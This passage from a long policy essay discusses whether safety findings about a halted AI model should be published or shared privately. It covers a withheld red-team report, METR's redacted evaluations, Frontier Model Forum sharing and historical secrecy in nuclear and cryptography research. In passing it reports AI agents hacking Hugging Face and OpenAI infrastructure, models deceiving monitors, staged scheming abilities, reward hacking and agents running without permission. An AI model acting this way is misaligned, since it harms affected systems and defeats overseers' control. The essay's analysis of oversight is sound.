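*Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) gives the organisers' account. It says the testers came from the 30 highest scorers in an earlier online round, which doesn't quite match The Decoder's figure of 40. Two teams attacked products from four developers, looking for failures in six categories of risk. The paper refers only to an "undisclosed" government partner and doesn't list the vulnerabilities.

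NIST did publish some of the programme's results, from a related pilot. *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*, by Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, describes tests of seven applications from five organisations, in scenarios such as planning meals and avoiding television spoilers.

A reviewer could have had a good reason to withhold parts of the Arlington report, since criminals could use the 139 working attacks until the companies fixed the flaws. That would justify delaying the report or removing the exact prompts, but not withholding the finding that NIST's risk categories were too vague, which no attacker could use. Because NIST won't comment, outsiders can't tell whether security played any part in the decision.

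The companies had representatives at the exercise, so their own developers may have learned of the flaws, but other developers and later red teams did not get the report. Yet in July 2025 the Trump administration's AI action plan called for this kind of testing.

### Google DeepMind's publication rules

A company can also use review to protect its products. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory, had begun vetting research papers more strictly. The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025) says the newspaper relied on seven current and former DeepMind scientists. Márquez writes in *A Google Innovation Was Crucial for the GPT Models* that papers on generative AI that the company considered strategic had to wait six months.

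Other papers never came out. ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* reports that these included comparisons that made Google's Gemini models look bad. DeepMind also blocked some papers on vulnerabilities in other companies' systems, to avoid seeming hostile. Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* mentions weaknesses in OpenAI's models. All these articles draw on the same Financial Times report, so they don't confirm it independently.

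DeepMind acknowledged that its policy had changed but said it still shared a lot of research, according to ITdaily. TipRanks' *Google's DeepMind tightens research release amid AI competition* gives the company's figure as hundreds of papers a year.

Commercial and safety reasons can both lead to withholding the same paper. One DeepMind researcher told the Financial Times that they couldn't imagine the company releasing the transformer paper now. A reviewer of research on a halted model might also hold back a paper like that, because the transformer saved so much compute.

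Commercial and safety motives lead to different decisions about unflattering results. A paper showing that a company's model is less safe than a rival's would do little to help anyone build a stronger model. A paper on a flaw in another company's system might help attackers for a while, but that company needs to know about the flaw. If one office makes both commercial and safety decisions and gives no reasons, it can easily cite safety to block an embarrassing paper.

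Restrictions on publishing can also drive researchers away. One anonymous researcher called being unable to publish "a career killer", and ITdaily reports that some people left DeepMind because of the restrictions. Anyone running a research exemption would need excellent safety researchers, who might prefer a job where they could share their work.

Researchers whose paper has been blocked can sometimes speak publicly instead, but their contracts may discourage it. In autumn 2026, DeepMind staff in Britain protested against a contract clause that barred them from criticising Google for life, as IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* reports. On October 30 a Google executive told staff that the company wouldn't enforce the clause against people who leave. Google has dropped the post-employment restriction for new hires but hasn't changed existing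 contracts. A spokesperson said Google had "always encouraged an open dialogue about safety and responsibility", according to NDTV's *Google AI Staff Want Freedom To Warn Public About Risks*.

British law overrides such clauses when a worker reveals certain kinds of wrongdoing or danger in the public interest. One employee feared the clause would intimidate colleagues anyway. The law might not protect a researcher who simply thought a secret analysis of a halted model was wrong.

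### What outside evaluators can publish

METR has gradually gained more freedom to publish. It did its early work on GPT-4 and Claude under non-disclosure agreements, and said in *Clarifying METR's auditing role* that nobody should regard that work as an audit. Some later agreements required it to submit reports to the companies for approval.

OpenAI reviewed METR's 2025 evaluation of GPT-5 before publication. Lucas Sato of METR later listed the cuts in a forum comment. They included details of a checklist of assurances, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and background on an interim report. He said none of them affected METR's conclusions or tone, and that such a review was reasonable for a report not meant as formal oversight.

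In early 2026, METR assessed the risk that AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI might start running without human knowledge or permission. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) explains that the companies had no right to approve the public report. They saw a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor edits after their comments. But each company decided which of its non-public information could appear, and could leave the project silently before agreeing to any disclosure. If the most worrying company had left, readers might never have known that it took part.

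| METR's work | Company's control over the public report | How readers learned of cuts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 evaluation (2025) | OpenAI reviewed it before publication | A note in the report, then Sato's list |
| Four-company assessment (early 2026) | Each company could remove or anonymise its non-public information | A general statement, with details only for cuts METR considered highly relevant |
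| Hugging Face investigation (August 2026) | OpenAI could remove any non-public information beyond the broad scope and terms of the work | A general statement, plus descriptions of some cuts in wording both sides accepted |

In the general statement, METR says whether it thinks a company removed anything else that was important to the conclusions. This is useful because METR knows what is missing, but readers have to trust its judgement. In the four-company assessment, METR admits that companies removed some interesting supporting details without any note in the text.

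METR is also open about the pressure it faces. It sometimes left out unflattering claims about a company if they were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. One reader commented that "the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation". During the Hugging Face investigation, METR worried that its report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders after future incidents. METR says this worry affected how it drafted the report and what it cut, but it stands by its conclusions.

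### Two reports on the Hugging Face incident

OpenAI published its own 37-page report on the incident on the same day as METR and Redwood's 91-page joint report, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI drew on METR's investigation for its own report and could cut non-public information from the joint report. But the METR team didn't see OpenAI's report before it was published, and checking its claims was outside the agreed scope.

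OpenAI also limited the investigation to the period from June 26 to July 13, which left out a later incident in which its agents broke into OpenAI's own infrastructure. The agreed questions didn't cover how the behaviour arose in training, how well OpenAI's safeguards worked or how good its internal investigation was. METR took no payment, though it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

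Within these limits, METR got a lot of access. OpenAI provided more than a thousand unredacted transcripts and made nine researchers available for questions. METR calls the exercise an excellent precedent, but a commenter on a forum copy of the report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, called OpenAI's terms extremely restrictive. The commenter wanted investigators to have editorial independence and the kind of access given to the US agency that investigates transport accidents, and argued that the law should require this after serious incidents if companies wouldn't agree to it.

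Commercial secrecy can be hard to separate from safety. OpenAI cited its intellectual property when it removed information about how the main model was trained and used, but a safety reviewer might have made the same cut. The missing information might have helped readers understand why the model behaved as it did.

According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants future investigators to be able to run every model involved, try to reproduce its behaviour, and search the training data for similar incidents. METR couldn't do any of this with the main model in the attack.

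Anthropic has let outsiders judge its redactions in at least one case. METR read Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models, including a small amount of text that Anthropic intended to remove, and agreed with the report's assessment of the risk. However, Anthropic had chosen the evidence and written the argument, so METR was critiquing Anthropic's case rather than building its own.

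An evaluator who works inside a company can look for evidence that the company wouldn't have thought to include. METR has already taken part in an embedded red-teaming exercise at Anthropic, and first discussed some of the findings publicly in its Frontier Risk Report. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI pledged to admit embedded evaluators. How much the public learns from these evaluators will depend on whether they can publish conclusions that the host company dislikes.

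### Can cleared reviewers replace publication?

The best reply to the case for openness is that cleared reviewers, who have permission to see secret material, can check a finding more thoroughly than ordinary readers can. Readers of a normal paper would not get a thousand full transcripts and the chance to question nine of the people involved. Cleared reviewers could also rerun the main experiments on a halted model, which nobody else should be able to do. They could then tell governments and the public whether the result held up, without revealing the method.

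Reviewers can also take precautions against leaks. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of secrecy. At the strictest level, only researchers directly involved know about a non-public model, and they refer to it by a codename. Still, every extra organisation with access is another target for attackers. METR disclosed that in 2026 attackers stole one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive.

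This reply is strong for checking a particular experiment but weaker for finding problems nobody has thought to look for. A handful of reviewers with a few days will miss things that a larger community might notice over several years. Arora and colleagues took a year to show that the toy tasks behind H3 were too easy, and they could do so because the tasks and the model were public. Cleared reviewers also can't pass a secret method on to the many safety researchers who might improve it. Developers could share results privately among themselves, but university researchers would probably be left out.

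Whoever chooses the reviewers can influence the verdict. A developer might prefer people it gets on with, while a government might exclude foreigners or its own critics. For an international halt, reviewers from several countries would be more convincing, though each country would have to trust the others not to use what their reviewers learned.

Even good reviewers are of limited use to the public if they can't report what they find. The Arlington red team had access to the systems and found 139 ways past their safeguards, but its report was never published. Cleared reviewers would need the right to publish their verdict, including any disagreement, without approval from the developer or the government. They could leave out details that would help someone build a stronger model and still tell the public that a supposed fix had failed.

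## How could safety results reach other developers without being made public?

AI companies already have private channels with one another, which the developer of a halted model could use to warn rivals about a dangerous flaw. Sharing a fix is harder, because the companies that most need it are also best able to use it to build a stronger model.

A fix for reward hacking, for example, could also help a developer train more capable agents. A company finishing a model similar to the halted one would need the fix urgently, but would also have the chips and engineers to train such agents with it. A university group could do far less harm with the fix, but it has no dangerous model to use it on.

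Sharing a safety fix privately with other developers would work best under a broad halt. The halt would stop those developers from using the fix in a large training run, and secrecy would keep it from covert projects and states outside the agreement. If the halt covered only one model, secrecy would do little to prevent a stronger one, because the developers who received the fix could use it to train one.

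### What AI companies already share

The main channel is the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set up in 2023. Amazon and Meta joined a year later. In March 2025 all the members signed a voluntary agreement to share information about serious risks from frontier models, according to the Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. No Chinese company belongs to the Forum, and neither does xAI.

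The agreement lets members share three kinds of information. The first is flaws in models, such as jailbreaks (ways around a model's safeguards). The second is details of people trying to steal or manipulate models. The third is "capabilities of concern", such as the ability to help with biological weapons, carry out cyberattacks or operate without human control.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists the only nine purposes for which a member may use what it learns. These include testing models, strengthening safeguards and creating training data to correct a known safety problem, but not making a model more capable.

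A warning that a halted model deceives the people monitoring it would probably fit the agreement, either as a flaw or as a concerning capability. It is less clear whether a general alignment method or an explanation of a model's inner workings would. Safety research is one of the nine permitted uses, but it isn't one of the three kinds of information that members agreed to share.

Little public evidence shows how well the agreement works. In February 2026, the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* said that members had exchanged security flaws, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols, and that this had helped them make their models safer. It gave no figures on how often they did so and no example of a model that changed as a result. The full agreement isn't public. *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem*, an online forum comment, says its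 writer couldn't find out how the Forum enforces the agreement, or whether it does.

Enforcing limits on use would matter a great deal for findings about a halted model. Developers could respect such limits fairly easily for a list of jailbreak prompts, which has few other uses, but much less easily for an idea about training, because an engineer who has read it can't forget it when designing the next product. If that product turned out to be unusually capable, it would be hard to prove where the idea came from.

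### Telling other developers first

In software security, people who find a flaw in a program usually tell its maker before anyone else, a practice called coordinated disclosure. They set a deadline, often 90 days, and publish the flaw once the maker has released a patch or the deadline has passed. This gives users time to protect themselves and keeps the maker from ignoring the problem forever.

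Private disclosure can work even when many companies have the same flaw. In June 2017, Google researchers told the chip designers Intel, AMD and Arm about weaknesses in most modern processors, later named Spectre and Meltdown. The companies planned a joint announcement for January 9, 2018, but made it six days early, partly because outsiders had noticed odd changes to the Linux operating system, which were part of the fix, and started guessing the reason for them.

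AI companies have shared some safety findings through the Frontier Model Forum, which notified researchers at other member companies about several jailbreaks that Anthropic discovered and about OpenAI's reports on threats. Sharing is useful because developers train their models on similar data with similar methods, so a flaw in one company's model may well exist in another's.

Unlike most software flaws, a flaw in an AI model may have no patch. Programmers can usually find and correct faulty lines of code, but nobody can locate a flaw in a neural network that way, and further training may hide a behaviour without removing its cause. A developer that has released a model's weights also can't update the copies other people have downloaded.

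A strict 90-day deadline could do harm, because everyone would learn how to trigger a flaw even if no developer could fix it by then. But without a deadline, companies could keep quiet indefinitely and go on selling models with the flaw. One compromise would be to announce at the deadline that the flaw exists and which developers know about it, but hold back the details until somebody has a working fix. Companies would then still be under some pressure to find one.

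Coordinated disclosure works best for reports of misbehaviour, because these usually give a rival little that would help it build its own models. It works less well for fixes, because the developer who receives the information early is also the one who might misuse it.

### A closed network of researchers

Soares's proposed network would bring together people from different organisations who promise not to use its findings to advance the frontier. A commenter on *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous* suggests that members of such a network sign non-disclosure agreements, consult a common list of trusted people and organisations, and use agreed security levels for their messages. They might also have a forum that isn't on the public internet. The commenter accepts that all this would slow research down and doesn't know of a way that would slow it less.

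A company that sells frontier models can hardly promise not to advance the frontier. The network must therefore either exclude such companies, in which case a fix never reaches the models that need it, or accept a weaker promise, perhaps something like the Forum's permitted uses. A broad halt would make the stronger promise easier to give, because the companies would already have stopped advancing the frontier, though they might not want the promise to bind them after the halt ended.

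Another commenter thinks people underestimate the downsides of secrecy because they imagine interpretability as a series of big insights. If it advances mainly through better tools, it needs thousands of users to find bugs and suggest small improvements. This commenter would accept AI capabilities being six months further ahead in five years if everyone could then look inside their models fairly easily. A network could partly address this objection by publishing tools that work on any model and keeping only the findings from the halted model to itself.

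A third objection is that caution may put the wrong people in the lead, because researchers who take the danger seriously would slow down or stop sharing, while those who expect alignment to happen without deliberate effort would carry on.

### Warnings in stages

Pistillo and Stix (2024) propose in *Pre-Deployment Information Sharing* that developers warn governments long before a model becomes dangerous enough to halt. They break each dangerous ability down into simpler abilities that a model must have first. For example, a bank robber can't open a vault without knowing how to pick locks, which in turn requires good hand-eye coordination.

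Pistillo and Stix sketch how zones of increasing ability, leading up to a red line, might look for scheming, which means secretly pursuing goals that the developer didn't intend. A model must be able to reason that other people can affect it before it can reason about undermining their oversight. Further along, it can lie about its abilities or goals during tests. In the last stages, it can do this under strong oversight and, finally, cheat on tests without anyone noticing.

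The exchange of information would follow the zones:

1. A developer reports each ability as soon as its own tests reveal it, before releasing the model.
2. The report goes to a government AI safety institute, which employs technical experts and doesn't compete with the developer.
3. The institute protects the information more strictly as the model gets closer to the red line, and classifies it if necessary.
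4. The institute shares it with institutes in other countries that can keep it secure.

The main advantage of sharing results privately is earlier warning. Pistillo and Stix complain that companies tend to disclose abilities only when they release a model. They consider even the European Union's AI Act too slow, because it gives developers up to two weeks to report that a model has reached the Act's threshold for "high-impact capabilities".

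A halted model would already have crossed the red line, so the scheme would be most useful for models still approaching it. An institute that knew the order in which the halted model had acquired its abilities could tell another developer what to test for next, without revealing much about how to produce those abilities. However, the scheme is designed for warnings and wouldn't by itself deliver fixes. Companies would also have to agree on the zones, and the zones for scheming are only an illustration.

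The institutes would need enough money and staff to understand the reports. According to the Slovenian article *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco* in Delo, the main US agency for testing AI has a budget of only $15 million a year, while Britain's AI Security Institute has nearly $90 million.

### Leaks

Every extra recipient could leak a finding. Stricter security and classification both reduce this risk, but classifying a finding might shut out researchers who are foreign citizens.

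The halted model's developer could reduce the risk by sending rivals only a test that detects the flaw, without explaining its cause. Or it could give the test to a safety institute, which would run it on a rival's model and report only the result. Either way, the rival would find out whether its model had the flaw while learning less about the halted model. The rival would still have to find its own fix, which could take too long if its model was already in use.

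### Competition law

Competition law (antitrust law in the US) restricts cooperation between rival companies because they might use it to fix prices or hold back better products. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that companies could break this law by exchanging technical safety information directly, and recommends that a third party, either a government agency or a private body, handle the exchange. The Frontier Model Forum already does this for its members, after working with their experts and lawyers for about a year to set limits on the exchange. A government that ordered a halt could also make it explicitly legal to share certain findings.

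Companies also worry about regulators. The Frontier Model Forum warns that companies will share less if taking part in a voluntary exchange can trigger a legal duty to report. This would be a serious problem during a halt, because a company that admitted its model had the same flaw might have that model halted too. The Forum would use voluntary sharing for near misses and early warning signs, and keep it separate from mandatory reporting. This seems reasonable for minor faults, but if a second model met the danger condition, regulators would need to know, even if the evidence was first shared voluntarily.

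### Trade secrets

The comment on the Forum suggests that company lawyers and press officers might let researchers share safety work with other laboratories even when they wouldn't let them publish it, since there would be less risk of bad publicity. This is plausible for an embarrassing result, but less convincing for a valuable training method, which a developer may want to hide from those laboratories because they are its competitors.

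One remedy is to give the company something in return for sharing. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024) proposes that only developers who contribute information should receive any. Pistillo and Stix like the idea of a neutral body that removes company names before passing information on. That would hide the source of a flaw common to many models, but if only one model in the world had been halted, everyone would know whose it was.

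### Academics and small developers

A rule that only contributors receive information would exclude most university researchers and small companies that adapt other developers' models, because they rarely have a frontier model to report on. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* proposes giving independent experts much the same safety information as developers get. The Forum plans to try sharing information with companies that aren't members, starting with other frontier developers.

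Small developers may not need the findings themselves. If a flaw appears only in very capable models, most of their models won't have it. Where a model does have the flaw, a finished safeguard or a set of test questions could be enough. The Frontier Model Forum intends to share tools that are too sensitive to publish, and it could offer some of them to small companies under the same limits on use. Academics are harder to provide for because they need to see how a method works to improve it. The developer could let a few of them study the method on its premises, but they would have to give the developer some control over what they publish.

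### Distrust between the United States and China

Rival countries have shared safety technology before. In the early 1960s, the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for devices that prevent anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without permission. Both countries benefited from avoiding an accident, and the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing how the weapons worked.

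Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, use this example in a study of what countries like the United States and China could work on together. They ask whether cooperation would:

- advance AI capabilities worldwide
- help a rival catch up or pull ahead
- expose other sensitive information, for instance about weapons or power grids
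- give a rival an opportunity to do harm, such as by hiding a back door in shared software

They apply these questions to four areas and judge two of them easier than the other two. They don't rank the areas within each pair or address how much cooperation would help.

| Area | Judgement | Main considerations |
|---|---|---|
| Ways to verify claims about AI | Easier | Checking how much compute a developer used doesn't improve its models, but inspectors might learn about its hardware |
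| Shared protocols and standards | Easier | Countries mostly write down what they all know already, though each may push for rules that favour it |
| Shared infrastructure | Harder | Chips and research software can also help people build stronger or more harmful systems |
| Tests of what models can do | Harder | Tests for weapons-related abilities can involve national secrets |

Bucknall and colleagues think countries could still cooperate in the harder areas, but the ranking is discouraging for findings about a halted model. Cooperation in the easier areas would help countries check that a halt was working, agree on how to report incidents and set standards for protecting weights. Elicitation results would mostly fall under testing, one of the harder areas, and methods for correcting a model's behaviour aren't among the four areas. For these methods, the nuclear example suggests asking whether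 the developer can explain the fix without explaining what makes the model so capable. A rule for when an agent must ask permission might pass that test, but a new training method probably wouldn't.

The two governments have started with something much smaller: a regular dialogue about the risks and benefits of AI and a "bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents, announced in September 2026 after a summit in Washington. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements. In November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said that each country would be able to warn the other quickly about serious incidents involving its own models, according to *США и Китай создают прямой канал связи по вопросам искусственного интеллекта* (2026), an article from the Azerbaijani outlet Report.

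The US and China have published few other details about the channel. VietNamNet's *Mỹ và Trung Quốc thiết lập đường dây nóng* reports that when they announced it, neither government had defined what counts as an incident or named the agency that would use it. In mid-November it was still unclear who would staff the channel and what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

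Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, thinks an alert might follow if an AI agent broke into websites or other online systems in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, also interviewed, expects the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

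Triolo adds that each government would first have to make its own companies report incidents. Delo notes that no US federal law requires this, although some states have passed such laws. China's government has more power over its companies, but it divides oversight among several agencies, and many of the best technical experts work at institutes that can't demand access to a company's models.

None of these descriptions covers the exchange of safety results. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reports that Bessent came closer when he said the two countries expected to share best practices for testing advanced models before release. General testing procedures might count as protocols, one of the easier areas, but the tests themselves would fall into a harder one. According to VietNamNet, President Trump has ruled out sharing American AI advances with China because he believes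 the United States is far ahead. He might well consider a safety fix that also makes models more useful to be one of those advances.

The Chinese and American governments scheduled their next round of talks for November 27, according to 聯合新聞網's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a Taiwanese report. They would need to settle whether halting a model counts as an incident. If it doesn't, a company could halt a model because of a flaw that rivals in the other country were about to reproduce, and neither government would have to warn the other.

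## What happened when other fields reviewed science before publication?

Physicists, cryptographers, virologists and former intelligence officers have had their work reviewed before publication, with mixed results. In 1940, American physicists kept findings about nuclear fission out of print, which may have slowed Germany's work on a reactor. Cryptographers voluntarily showed papers to a US intelligence agency, which objected to very few. A US panel tried to restrict two papers on bird flu but gave up four months later because nobody could find a workable way to send the details only to people who needed them. Former US intelligence officers must submit their writing for review for the rest of their lives, and some have waited many months for a decision.

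### Fission papers in 1939 and 1940

In early 1939, physicists learned that a uranium nucleus releases neutrons when a neutron splits it. If enough of these split other nuclei, they cause a chain reaction, which could be used in a power station or a bomb. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist in New York, had feared such a bomb for years and wanted to keep the research from Nazi Germany. In *Scientists with a secret*, Weart uses letters, telegrams and interviews to reconstruct Szilard's campaign for secrecy.

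Szilard's group proposed that authors send their papers to journals as usual, to establish who had made a discovery first, but that the journals delay printing them. Laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would exchange the manuscripts privately. Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, had answered Szilard's first plea for secrecy with "Nuts!", but he agreed to follow the majority. A team in Washington also agreed, and two prominent British physicists offered support.

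Frédéric Joliot's team in Paris refused to join the pact, which was enough to defeat it. They believed in open science and doubted that everyone would keep to such an unusual agreement. If someone else published first, they might also lose the credit and, as a result, their research funding. A false news report had also led them to believe that Americans had already announced the same discovery. On April 22, 1939, they published an estimate that each fission released three to four neutrons. The true figure is about 2.5, but their paper convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was possible. Scientists in Britain and Germany alerted their governments, and official research programmes followed.

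War made secrecy easier to accept. By the end of 1939, scientists in France, Germany and Britain were withholding papers on nuclear fission, while Americans were still publishing theirs. When the physicist Leo Szilard asked a US government committee for help, an admiral at its meeting suggested that the physicists censor themselves.

In 1940, Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, asked journal editors to send fission papers to a committee of scientists before printing them. The committee passed the papers around by mail, released the harmless ones and showed the rest only to a limited number of researchers. Breit expected to publish the withheld papers later with their original dates, so that the authors would get credit. Weart dates the start of this effort to about June, while Smyth, in *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the official US account of the bomb project,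 puts Breit's proposal in April.

Breit had no legal power over anyone, yet within weeks his committee controlled all American publication on fission. Some papers stayed secret for years. The paper announcing the discovery of plutonium came out several months after the bombing of Nagasaki in August 1945, according to *When Scientific Publishing was Withheld*, karvind's summary of an article from the publisher of the *Physical Review*, the main American physics journal.

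### One measurement that stayed secret

Most reactor designs of the time needed a moderator, a material that slows neutrons down so that they split more uranium. Graphite, a form of carbon, was a cheap candidate, but it would work only if the carbon absorbed hardly any neutrons. In spring 1940, Fermi and his student Herbert Anderson measured the absorption and found it extremely small. Szilard asked Fermi not to publish the value. Fermi lost his temper, but he complied when George Pegram, a senior Columbia physicist, later made the same request.

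German scientists did their own experiments later that year and wrongly concluded that carbon absorbed too many neutrons. They switched to deuterium, a rare form of hydrogen, and never got enough of it. Secrecy kept them from seeing an American paper that could have corrected their mistake. Weart writes that publishing the American value for carbon's absorption might conceivably have changed the course of the war.

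Of the four histories, this is the clearest example of how withholding a finding can set back a rival. Secrecy worked because the number was hard to measure and very few people had it. Findings about a halted model could be even better protected, because outsiders couldn't repeat the measurement at all.

The secrecy also hurt America's future allies. French physicists who had escaped to England preferred deuterium too, and the British followed their lead. Weart thinks the graphite result could have led them to a different approach.

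Two other papers from 1940 show how hard it can be for authors to recognise a dangerous result. In May, Louis Turner of Princeton wrote that neutrons should turn the common form of uranium into a new element that would be fissionable. The element was plutonium, and Turner had unknowingly described the easiest route to an atomic bomb. He agreed to delay the paper. But on June 15, the *Physical Review* printed a report by two Berkeley physicists who had observed the first step of the same process but hadn't connected it with fission. A reviewer who had read both papers could have made the connection. The protests that followed the report's publication helped Breit win support for his committee.

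### What the silence told Soviet physicists

The Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov co-discovered that uranium nuclei sometimes split without being hit by a neutron. Ptak, a bookseller who writes about the history of science, notes that Flerov's paper on this appeared in the *Physical Review* in 1940. In 1942, while serving in the Red Army, Flerov looked through recent foreign journals and noticed that articles on nuclear topics had disappeared. He inferred that Western scientists were secretly working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin urging him to restart Soviet research, according to Scientific Russia's *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров*.

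Flerov's clue was fairly easy to find. American scientific bodies had announced their voluntary censorship, and TIME reported during the war that the *Physical Review* had gone from two issues a month to one because it had so little new research it could print.

It is unclear how much difference Flerov's letter made. Soviet spies had reported on the British and American effort shortly after Germany invaded in June 1941 (Högselius and Klüppelberg, *Bomb geographies*). Even earlier, in February 1941, Maslov had argued from recently published research, most of it foreign, that a chain reaction was feasible (*Letter from V.A. Maslov to People's Commissar of Defence of USSR*). Flerov's inference probably strengthened a case that other people were already making.

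A stop in publication might reveal less about a halted model, because the developer would probably have announced the halt and the reason for it. But if researchers regularly published on how the model plans, remembers and deceives, and only the papers on memory suddenly stopped, a rival would have a good idea of where to look. Breit's committee partly avoided this problem by restricting papers across the whole field of fission, so readers could tell that fission mattered without learning that graphite was important.

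### Ideas that are "born secret"

After the war, US law replaced the physicists' voluntary arrangement. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, a model for some AI proposals, information about designing, making or using atomic weapons is "born secret". According to EBSCO's reference article, this means it is classified from the moment anyone thinks of it. The government has argued that this includes an author's own original work. The reason given in a legal brief that Goodale quotes is that officials need a chance to assess the information before it gets out.

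The best-known test of the rule came in 1979, when a small magazine called *The Progressive* planned to print an article by Howard Morland, a freelance writer, on how a hydrogen bomb works. The government offered to rewrite the article without the restricted information, and the magazine refused. On March 9, Judge Robert Warren temporarily blocked publication, and he later issued a preliminary injunction to block it while the case continued. The injunction is one of the few US court orders to stop the publication of a story, according to the Free Speech Center's *United States v. Progressive, Inc.*

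Warren weighed two possible mistakes. Wrongly stopping the magazine would seriously damage the right to free speech, while wrongly letting it publish might contribute to a nuclear war. *U.S. v. The Progressive* quotes his reasoning that in that case "our right to life is extinguished and the right to publish becomes moot". Experts disagreed about the danger. The physicist Hans Bethe supported the ban, but Morland recalls in *The 1979 Bethe - Kidder Correspondence* that Ray Kidder, who designed nuclear weapons for the government, became the magazine's star witness.

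Warren's reasoning is difficult to limit, though it would be tempting to apply it to a dangerous AI finding. Almost any restriction looks justified if the alternative is the end of the world and nobody has to show how likely that is. A court would still need to ask how much the particular article increased the risk.

The ban lasted six months and nineteen days, according to *The H-Bomb Case*. Then the same information appeared elsewhere, the government dropped the case, and *The Progressive* printed the article in November. Because the case had ended, no higher court ruled on whether the ban, or the born-secret rule behind it, was constitutional.

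The attempt at censorship may have backfired. In the issue that carried the article, The Progressive claimed that the case had exposed far more technical information than Morland had, and admitted that his article contained some errors. The magazine had an obvious interest in saying so, but government lawyers also said that some of the secret documents they had given the court were more sensitive than the article, according to a press report, *H-Bomb Scientists Suspected of Leaks*. To justify the ban, the lawyers had to explain why the information was dangerous, and that explanation had to be kept secret too. Anyone who gives written reasons for blocking a paper on a halted model would face the same problem.

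By 1979, the knowledge was also much harder to contain than the graphite measurement had been. A freelance writer had assembled most of it, and others could publish it while he was under a court order, so stopping one magazine from publishing achieved little.

### Cryptographers and the National Security Agency

The US government also tried to control private research on codes. *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980), a report by the House Committee on Government Operations, examined these efforts alongside the born-secret rule. The National Security Agency (NSA) breaks other countries' codes and protects American ones. In the 1970s, university researchers began to publish powerful new encryption methods, some of which the NSA would have had trouble breaking.

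*Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein, 1982) describes how badly the first attempts at control went. In 1977, an NSA employee warned the organisers of a conference by letter that speakers might be breaking the law on arms exports. He gave only his home address, and the NSA's director later denied that the agency had tried to suppress the research. The conference went ahead. The following year, the patent office ordered George Davida, a Wisconsin computer scientist, to keep an encryption device secret or face up to two years in prison. It gave no reason, no end date and no indication that he could appeal. Officials lifted the order within months, after widespread protests.

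Research grants led to a further dispute in 1980, when the NSA warned that publishing the likely results of work by Leonard Adleman and Ronald Rivest could seriously harm national security. The National Science Foundation, which funds much of America's university research, decided to support both men anyway. Adleman's grant required him to submit any results that might need classification and to wait up to 60 days for a decision. Rivest's university, MIT, objected to this wording and negotiated its own. MIT already sent its cryptography papers to the NSA at the same time as it sent them to other experts for comment.

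A nine-member Public Cryptography Study Group, which included researchers, university administrators and the NSA's chief lawyer, then looked for a compromise. It rejected compulsory review, partly because its members had no security clearance and couldn't judge how much secrecy was necessary. They also expected researchers to cooperate more readily with a voluntary system.

The group recommended that authors send their papers to the NSA when they submitted them to a journal. The NSA would return them promptly and explain, as far as it could, any cuts or delays it proposed. An author who disagreed could appeal to a panel of five, two chosen by the NSA's director and three by the president's science adviser. Even then, neither the author nor the journal would have to comply.

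Davida, a member of the group, cast the only dissenting vote. He argued that basic research was hard to separate from knowledge that applied directly to real systems, and that a voluntary system could be a first step towards a compulsory one. He had some reason to worry about compulsion. By April 1982, Bobby Inman, the CIA's deputy head and a former NSA director, had twice told scientists that the government might impose restraint if they didn't practise it themselves, as The MacNeil-Lehrer Report's *Cryptography* (1982) recounts.

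The early results were encouraging. By 1982, the NSA had handled about 46 papers under the new procedures and raised security concerns about two, both of which were resolved to everyone's satisfaction. No later count appears to be public, and we can't tell from these figures whether authors withheld their most sensitive papers from review. The NSA itself feared that a "blockbuster" paper, one reporting a radical breakthrough, might escape review. It also disliked reviewing papers while journals were already considering them.

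Wallerstein thinks cryptography was unusually easy to review. The field had only a few dozen researchers, most of whom worked together, and they published fewer than 100 papers a year. Few of the papers caused problems, and the NSA's own staff understood the subject. Research on a halted model might also involve few people, but it would be harder to review. The NSA could compare a new result with existing codes, whereas a reviewer of AI research would have to guess how a finding might help someone build a model that doesn't exist yet.

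Open research in cryptography survived. Adleman and Rivest are two of the three inventors of RSA, an encryption method that later protected much of online banking and shopping. Wallerstein had pointed out in 1982 that too much secrecy could harm national security, because businesses needed strong encryption to defend themselves. But conflicts between researchers and the government continued. The National Academies' *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) mentions disputes over review clauses in research grants and over export rules, which officials had applied to talks at scientific meetings inside the United States.

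### Two papers on bird flu

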